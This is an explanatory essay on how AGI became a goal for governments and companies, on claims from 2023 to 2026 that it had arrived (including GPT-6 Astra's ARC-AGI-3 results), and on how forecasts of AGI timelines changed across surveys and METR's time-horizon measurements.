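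### Washington and the Manhattan Project

Governments adopted the goal later than companies, mostly because of rivalry between countries. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his long essay "Situational Awareness" that AGI would decide the balance of power between the United States and China and that the American government would end up running the project. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as matching or exceeding people in every cognitive domain and surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most researchers call superintelligence.

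The commission proposed long-term federal contracts for leading AI and cloud companies, and the highest priority for AI in defence supply, rather than a government laboratory. Success was also easier to judge in the Manhattan Project, because people could see whether a bomb exploded. A programme to "acquire" AGI would need someone to decide whether it had succeeded, a question OpenAI and Microsoft had failed to settle between themselves.

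A more serious objection came in March 2025 from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in "Superintelligence Strategy". They pointed out that China would not sit still while its rival openly built a machine that might give it permanent dominance. It might sabotage the data centres or worse. The argument is strongest if both governments believe such a machine is near, because a state that thinks AGI is hype has no reason to attack a building full of chips. (Three months later Wang was running Meta's superintelligence lab, so he evidently objected to a state project rather than to the goal.)

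The nearest thing to a national AGI project was Stargate, a private plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. President Trump hosted its announcement at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. SoftBank's head, Masayoshi Son, told the audience that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence was the goal after that. Trump offered help with permits and electricity but no federal money for construction. The event showed that a president was happy to publicly associate himself with the goal of AGI, which would have been hard to imagine in 2016, but it committed the government to very little.

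Official documents used more reserved language than Son. The order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose was to use AI and federal data to speed up scientific research. Congress came closer to planning for AGI in the annual defence law it passed in December 2025, which requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than today's, including AGI. In 1997 Mark Gubrud had complained that American military planners ignored such machines, which the law now requires them to consider.

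### Whether Beijing wants AGI

The case for a race to AGI depends on a rival also pursuing it. In China, the companies' aims are clearer than the government's. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that AGI was the company's primary objective, and by September he was calling it only a starting point for superintelligence. DeepSeek had drawn wide attention to its own ambitions on 20 January, the day before the Stargate announcement, by releasing R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public one. DeepSeek had trained the underlying language model on 2,048 Nvidia chips and put the cost of the final run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments and the purchase of the chips.

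The Chinese government's position is hard to determine, partly because its term for AGI is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the standard Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. A month later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, most of which would help an ordinary language-model company.

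William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology think the Chinese government is seriously pursuing general intelligence. They point to state support for approaches that do not rely on language models, including research on brain-inspired systems and robots. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2020 with government backing, and its director, Zhu Songchun, has long argued that language models lack the understanding a general intelligence needs. Other analysts, including Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, think Beijing mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and public services.

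The central government's firmest commitments support Chan's view. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan that August set measurable targets for how widely AI is used, not how intelligent it is. AI agents and smart devices are to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Still, an emphasis on applications doesn't prove that the Chinese government lacks interest in AGI. American export controls limit the advanced chips Chinese laboratories can buy, and a government that couldn't win on computing power would be sensible to compete on something else. It can also concentrate on applications while Alibaba and DeepSeek pursue AGI with their own money. The government's aim matters a great deal to the American commission, because if China mainly wants to put good models to use,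 such as in automating factories, an American crash programme to build AGI would not be racing a similar Chinese one.

### Where the goal did not spread

Universities only partly adopted AGI as a goal. Departments mostly kept hiring specialists in vision, robotics or language, whose students need problems they can finish with the computers available. One of the clearer exceptions is in China, where Zhu helped set up an undergraduate programme in general AI at Peking University.

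Companies with narrow products had even less reason to change. American regulators have authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, and they judge each for a stated use. Software that finds strokes on brain scans is no more likely to be authorised for that use if it can also do unrelated tasks. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is developing self-driving cars. Google DeepMind does narrow work alongside its general models, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

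A company can buy general models without adopting the goal of building AGI. In January 2026 Apple, which had never made AGI its stated aim, agreed to base the next version of its Siri assistant on Google's Gemini.

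## 2023 to 2026: claims that AGI has arrived, and how anyone could tell

Some researchers thought AGI had begun to arrive well before most of these companies adopted it as a goal. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sébastien Bubeck and 13 colleagues at Microsoft Research posted a paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They had spent months testing an early version of the model and concluded that it "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI.

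Bubeck and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had seen many standard tests during training, so they invented tasks that were unlikely to be on the internet. They asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for technical diagrams. OpenAI had trained this version only on text, so the model had to work out where to put the ovals and triangles without having seen a picture. The unicorn was crude but recognisable. The researchers then deleted the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, and it drew a new one on the head. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top.

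It also failed at some easy tasks. It got only 58% of short sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right when it answered at once, but did far better when it wrote out the steps.

A drawing of a unicorn shows that a model can do something, but not how often or how widely it can do similar things. Bubeck and colleagues admitted that their approach was "somewhat subjective and informal". Outsiders couldn't repeat the tests, because OpenAI released a later version of GPT-4 and did not disclose the model's training data. Bubeck and colleagues worked at Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor.

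Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further that October in their essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They compared the then leading language models to ENIAC, the general-purpose electronic computer of 1945.

ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people could program it for almost any calculation. The essay argued that the chatbots of 2023 were general in the same way, however much later models might improve on them. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a machine that masters it gains a much broader ability. In people, other abilities are less tied to language, since some who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

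The comparison with ENIAC fails in an important way. A slow computer with enough time and memory can finish any calculation that a fast one can, but a weak language model doesn't finish a hard proof by running for longer. Later models could therefore do things that earlier ones could not.

### Two ways of keeping score

Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way to assess such claims in November 2023 with "Levels of AGI", the grid that sets performance against breadth. They judged a machine by what it can do rather than how it works, so it doesn't have to be conscious to qualify. A machine that could do a job counts even if the law or customers' distrust keeps it out of that job.

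Autonomy has its own scale, which runs from tool to consultant to collaborator to an agent that acts alone. A hospital could therefore use a very capable general system only as a consultant without changing the system's place on the grid.

The grid does not include a list of tasks or define "most". It rates a general system "competent" if the system matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. If an assessor lists 100 tasks and the system passes 60, it qualifies if "most" means more than half but fails if "most" means 90. Another assessor could add 50 programming tasks that the system passes, raising its share from 60% to 73% with no change to the system. Morris and colleagues left the list for others to develop and expected it to keep changing.

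Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors supplied the missing tests in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". For the contents they turned to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human mental abilities into broad groups and many narrow skills, and which underlies most major intelligence tests. They chose ten broad abilities, gave each a maximum of 10%, and tested two OpenAI models:

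| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Only a score of 100% counts as AGI. The total is easy to misread, because a machine with full marks in nine abilities and none in storing memories would score 90% and still forget everything it learned at work. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out and compare such a machine to a person with amnesia. They also warn that developers can use a model's strength in one ability to hide a weakness in another, for example by giving a model that can't store memories a huge transcript of past conversations.

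The test is based on a theory of human abilities, which is both its appeal and its main weakness. Psychologists group narrow skills together because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, so a short test can estimate a broad ability. Nobody has shown that the same groupings hold for language models. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, which suggests that a machine can excel at one ability and lack another in ways that people rarely do.

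### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI already had human-level general intelligence. People credit each other with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without inspecting anyone's brain or demanding perfection or mastery of every field. Chen and colleagues thought it fair to judge machines by the same standard, and argued that the best language models met it.

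Part of their evidence was a 2025 experiment based on Turing's game. Interrogators exchanged typed messages with a person and a program for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, they chose it 73% of the time, so they were right 27% of the time. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time.

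Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their own short response in *Nature*, objected that such claims confuse high scores on tests, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. (Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of language models, had also co-written the Hendrycks definition, so he isn't opposed to testing for AGI.)

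The objection has force because an inference that works for people may not work for machines. Someone who passes a bar exam can usually also explain a contract to a worried client, but a model might have learned the first skill without the second. The objection is weaker against the solutions to open mathematical problems that Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discuss, because no model could have memorised an answer that nobody had found. Even so, solving such problems reveals little about whether the same system can run a shop.

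### "I do think we're there"

The boldest claims came from companies. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Sam Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. He still thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and said that declaring AGI would have no significance.

Greg Brockman came close to declaring that AGI had arrived on 3 September. He told reporters that, looking back in a couple of years, they might say AGI was created with Astra. In an interview that the AGI Society quotes, he added: "For me personally, I do think we're there." But Constantin reported that he left the decision "up to the reader". When someone asked for a formal declaration, he fell back on his description of AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the October 2025 contract,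 a formal declaration would have gone to the expert panel.

His case rested largely on Astra's ability to operate a computer. Fried describes a demonstration in which Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. It could lay out a circuit board in engineering software or draft a tax return. Brockman told Fortune (2026) that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than the single big moment he had once predicted.

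Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that "we've achieved AGI", after Fridman proposed testing for it by whether a machine could build a billion-dollar technology company. Huang suggested that an AI agent might create a popular app that made a fortune and then faded, but he put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

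According to TechSpot (2026), Huang sounded on both occasions as if he were trying to sell more chips. OpenAI also had a financial interest, since it was preparing to list its shares, and Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that it needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. But this financial interest doesn't explain why Altman was playing the word down. Investors may not have needed to hear it anyway. Roytburg (2026), *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, was headlined as an explanation of why "the market doesn't care".

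### How one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

Brockman could also point to a test result. Some people had already asked whether a model was AGI in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 did well on François Chollet's ARC puzzles. Chollet said it wasn't, because o3 still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks, according to Fortune (2024). His organisation, ARC Prize, then made harder puzzles. For the second version, it kept only tasks that at least two untrained members of the public had solved, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

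ARC-AGI-3, the third version, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player must press things to find out what they do, work out the goal, and then reach it. Wasted actions lower the score. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026.

Astra got either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, which is the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each setting of how much the model reasons before it acts:

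| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With OpenAI's features, extra reasoning barely changes Astra's score. Without them, Astra at maximum reasoning scores 34 points lower than it does with the features and no extra reasoning. In the standard harness, it apparently had more trouble retaining its conclusions than reaching them. The better run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

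Which number is right depends on the comparison. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because it treats every model the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. The proper comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

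The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because human players remember the last few minutes without writing them down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should solve the games in the standard harness, but a person who forgot everything between turns except a page of notes would probably struggle too.

Better memory features can't explain all of Astra's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar features, switched on for Sol in July, roughly tripled its score, which would still leave Sol far below Astra. But in a harness built by Nvidia, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. If a near-perfect score made Astra AGI, Opus 5 in that harness would be AGI too.

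The most surprising result was Astra's efficiency. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median for people who finished the level, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient, and conceded that they had not. It still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most of life.

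Scores on broader measures changed less. According to The Next Web, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI's launch results left out one of the company's own tests of economically useful work, the kind of work its Charter uses to define AGI.

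### Older tests and ten new tasks

On 10 September the AGI Society, which grew out of the early AGI conferences, compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years to check the claims. It noted that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of computer use and 41.4% on one of office automation. For Turing's game, and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't account for, the society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models. Other proposed tests require a body, including one from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak in which a machine must go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

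The society also distinguished Astra from OpenAI's other systems. Within days of Brockman's claim, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable unreleased model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check. A company can have all the abilities a definition requires without having them in one machine, a gap that Nilsson's employment test also left open.

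Marcus answered Huang with a list he had drawn up in late 2024 for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Seven of its ten tasks are things that capable people do:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing facts
- learn a new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases
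- produce 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check

The other three are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel. Marcus and Brundage said that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality, so a machine that did the first seven would still need to do one of these three.

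By this standard, no typical adult is generally intelligent, and few prizewinners are, since few novelists can also write flawless software. The list tests for a range of skills closer to that of a whole staff of professionals. It does cover ordinary competence that mathematics scores don't measure. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is good evidence that it could do the last of the seven tasks, and its success at ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence for the video game task. The proof might count as a prize-worthy discovery, but Astra didn't come up with it.

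### Goertzel and Bach

Two people who had wanted AGI when few others did were also unpersuaded. One of them, Goertzel, told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He found it useful but thought it lacked a creative spark. The first point may be a weaker objection than he intended, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do at a computer would easily meet Legg's definition, which requires only what people can typically do. The lack of creativity matters if AGI requires originality, but his evidence for it is a few days of personal use.

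Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to the resources used. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should be more compact than a person, have read far less, and still learn and reason much better. His standard is stricter than almost any published definition, but it reveals a gap in ARC Prize's result. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can, but it measures efficiency only by the actions a player takes inside the game. This excludes Astra's training on more than 100,000 chips before it started playing.

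### One invoice, two verdicts

Suppose a small firm uses Astra to record its invoices. On Monday a manager explains that delivery charges from one supplier belong in a separate account. The firm's software saves this as a note and shows it to Astra each morning, and on Thursday Astra records one of these charges correctly.

Astra passes on this task by Legg's definition because it did what a clerk would do. It would be AGI if it could do the same across the range of things people typically do. It still fails by the Hendrycks definition because its parameters are the same on Thursday as on Monday, so the model has stored nothing. The note is the kind of workaround that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. A zero for storing memories limits Astra's total score to 90%.

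If someone deletes the note, Astra gets the charge wrong and fails both tests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would presumably still call it AGI, since it can attempt whatever anyone types. All of them could agree on everything that happened in the office, but they disagree about whether the machine includes the notes and whether it has to be good at the work.

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, divides AGI into stages and puts Astra in the first. A system at that stage works "within a specific domain under close supervision". Most researchers have always used the term "narrow AI" for a machine that works in only one domain.

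## How forecasts changed as the goal became respectable

People had been predicting when AGI would arrive for more than sixty years before anyone announced that it had. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, examined 95 predictions made since 1950 that gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each prediction to a single year and counted the years between when it was made and that year.

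The predictions most often put AGI 15 to 25 years away, which is suspicious. A forecaster with good reason to expect AGI in 2000 would have said 40 years in 1960 and ten years in 1990. If the usual answer stays at about 20 years, forecasters may be choosing a date near enough to make the work seem relevant but too far off for anyone to check soon. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and they had put AGI about as far away as the newer ones did.

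Armstrong and Sotala also tested and rejected a popular theory that AI experts expect AGI to arrive towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

One explanation for the poor record of AGI forecasts is that feedback came slowly. People become good at forecasting when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicted in 1970 that AGI was 20 years away had to wait two decades for a single result.

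One of Armstrong and Sotala's main conclusions, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on an argument, but they took it to record whether an expert had made the prediction. Their "experts" therefore included Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the 1970 *Life* article quoting Minsky, while Goertzel and Hutter counted as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

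When Armstrong sorted the data again by occupation, 54% of AGI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. AGI researchers expected it sooner long before any of them had become rich from the work. They may have been too hopeful about their own projects, but people who think AGI is near also have more reason to work on it.

### Enthusiasts and highly cited researchers

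Surveys from the years when AGI was a fringe goal show the same divide. In 2006 the organisers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop asked their audience, which included all the workshop's surviving participants, when machines would first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of the 123 people who answered, 41% said it would take more than 50 years and another 41% said it would never happen.

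Three years later Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at the second full AGI conference. The respondents' median date for a 50% chance that a machine would pass Turing's test was 2040, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Goertzel and colleagues concluded that expecting human-level AGI soon was "not a fringe belief". Their sample can't support this, because everyone in it was attending a conference about building AGI. Their article even cites the Dartmouth poll.

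They also asked what would happen if governments or companies spent $100 billion a year on AGI. Most respondents thought it would bring the dates forward by only a few years, because they believed progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a small number of dedicated researchers. Several expected so much money to slow the field down by turning scholars into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues thought these answers were probably sincere, since the respondents would have benefited from the money. However, later progress depended heavily on computing power that only large investors could buy.

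Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, allows a more direct comparison. They asked four groups when there would be a 50% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford and 2050 among the 100 most cited authors in AI.

The ten-year gap is smaller than the Dartmouth poll might suggest. However, only 29% of the most cited authors replied, compared with 65% of the conference-goers. Authors who thought the question was silly could ignore the email, so those who answered may have taken AGI more seriously than their colleagues.

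The two groups seem to have disagreed more about Good's intelligence explosion than about the date of AGI. The conference-goers gave a median probability of 90% that a far superior machine would follow within 30 years of AGI, compared with 50% for the cited authors.

People usually quote the survey's overall median of 2040, but that figure depends on who was sampled. Toby Walsh points out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents came from the AGI conferences and only 29 were leading experts in AI.

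### How the question changes the answer

Later surveys reached many more mainstream researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) replied. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 round, which covered six venues and had 2,778 researchers take part.

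Each person gave three dates with probabilities, such as a 10% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The survey's forecast is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. The forecast for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

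But Grace and colleagues asked a different, randomly chosen set of respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. These respondents' forecast was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and the second date should be about the same as the first, or earlier.

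Nobody knows why this date is so much later. Before giving it, the people asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The category they named most often was computer and mathematical work, which is close to their own and in which AI has since advanced very quickly. They may still have been thinking of the job they named when they gave their date. They may also have been imagining when employers would actually replace people, although they were instructed not to.

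A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and the other half gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. On the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Grace and colleagues weighted the two methods equally, so the 2047 forecast is partly a compromise between them.

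A single date from such a survey is therefore weak evidence. The change between surveys is better evidence, because respondents faced the same mixture of wordings each time. Even the more cautious method in 2023 gave a shorter wait than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and researchers evidently changed their minds.

Forecasts may not have changed enough. Respondents to a 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in less than three years. This is only one of the survey's 39 tasks, and mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof. But the forecast was far too long, and long forecasts were the ones that people outside AGI circles had once considered respectable.

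### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

Earlier forecasts did not mean that most researchers accepted the companies' plans. In the AAAI panel's 2025 survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The panel asked about a method rather than a date, so someone who expected a new approach to produce AGI soon could have agreed with the majority. It is also unclear whether respondents counted reasoning models, which were then new, as a current approach.

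The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and "superforecasters", who have unusually good records of predicting other events. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that in the first results, the panel's experts expected human-level AI to take longer than leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did, who expected it between 2026 and 2029. The institute also asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average expert's answer was 23%. It first described this figure as the chance of rapid progress, which is how Wladawsky-Berger reports it, but corrected its report after readers noticed the difference.

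In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that such a system exists.

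The median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. But the institute asked for a date only on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the even-odds date must be later than that. (The calculation is rough, because the two medians may belong to different people.)

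| When | Who answered | What the machine must do | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Pass Turing's test | 2040 | 31 |
| 2012 | 72 people from AGI conferences | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 28 |
| 2013 | 29 of the most cited AI authors | The same | 2050 | 37 |
| 2016 | 352 machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
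| 2022 | 461 machine-learning authors | The same | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,714 AI authors | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | The institute's expert panel | Nearly all non-physical work, at a high professional standard | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

The dates in the table became later after 2013, so they do not show a steady approach to AGI. This was partly because the later surveys asked mainstream researchers about a harder milestone. The 2026 panel did not have to consider physical work, but still gave a later date than the researchers surveyed in 2023.

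### Extrapolating from measurements

Many forecasters now start from measured performance rather than asking people when AGI will arrive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the most influential measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. It used the results to estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%.

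Suppose a model completes 90% of the tasks that take a person ten minutes, 70% of those that take an hour and 50% of those that take four hours. Its time horizon at 50% success is four hours. This measures how long the tasks take a person, and the model might finish a four-hour task in five minutes. The model could not necessarily replace someone for four hours, since it fails half of these tasks. METR therefore also publishes a stricter horizon at 80% success, which is much shorter.

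At first the time horizon doubled about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR could check.

At this rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 3.3 times a year, which makes it about ten times longer. Public models would therefore reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in late 2027. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach only about 90 hours by then.

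The 270-hour figure is an extrapolation, because no model has done tasks that long. It assumes that whatever caused the recent doublings will continue, which a fitted curve can't show. METR would also struggle to test the prediction, since it would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each task. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

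Errors in those human times affect the estimated horizons more than the forecast dates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the earlier data and found that plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. But a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which at the current rate would move the date of any milestone by little more than four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

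A bigger worry is that equal increases in time horizon may not reflect equal improvements in AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of human time added a fairly steady amount of difficulty, which makes the recent trend more trustworthy than the early one. Nobody has enough data to know whether this continues for tasks that take hundreds of hours.

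Length is also only part of what makes a task difficult. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, which a computer can't easily do for either task.

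Everyday office work gives lower figures too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with records of how agents perform on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon for September is 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure from OpenAI's records, which works out to about 12 minutes.

This comparison exaggerates the problem, because someone reconstructed the 26.7 hours from other test scores. In May, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, about 15 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the tasks that employees set may also have been impossible for anyone. But even a fivefold or tenfold gap would matter to an employer. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard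 for an employee.

### Individual forecasts at the end of 2026

Shane Legg has kept almost the same date over this period. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged, with an average date of 2028. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI", a machine that meets his plain definition, existing before 2028 at better than even, and provisionally at 65% ("Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot", November 2026).

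Demis Hassabis, Legg's co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to "'It's Soon'" (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). His date is a little later than Legg's, but his definition of AGI is much harder to meet, because it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a machine that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which few people could do.

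In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

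Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the subject on Patel's podcast two weeks later, was more sceptical. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

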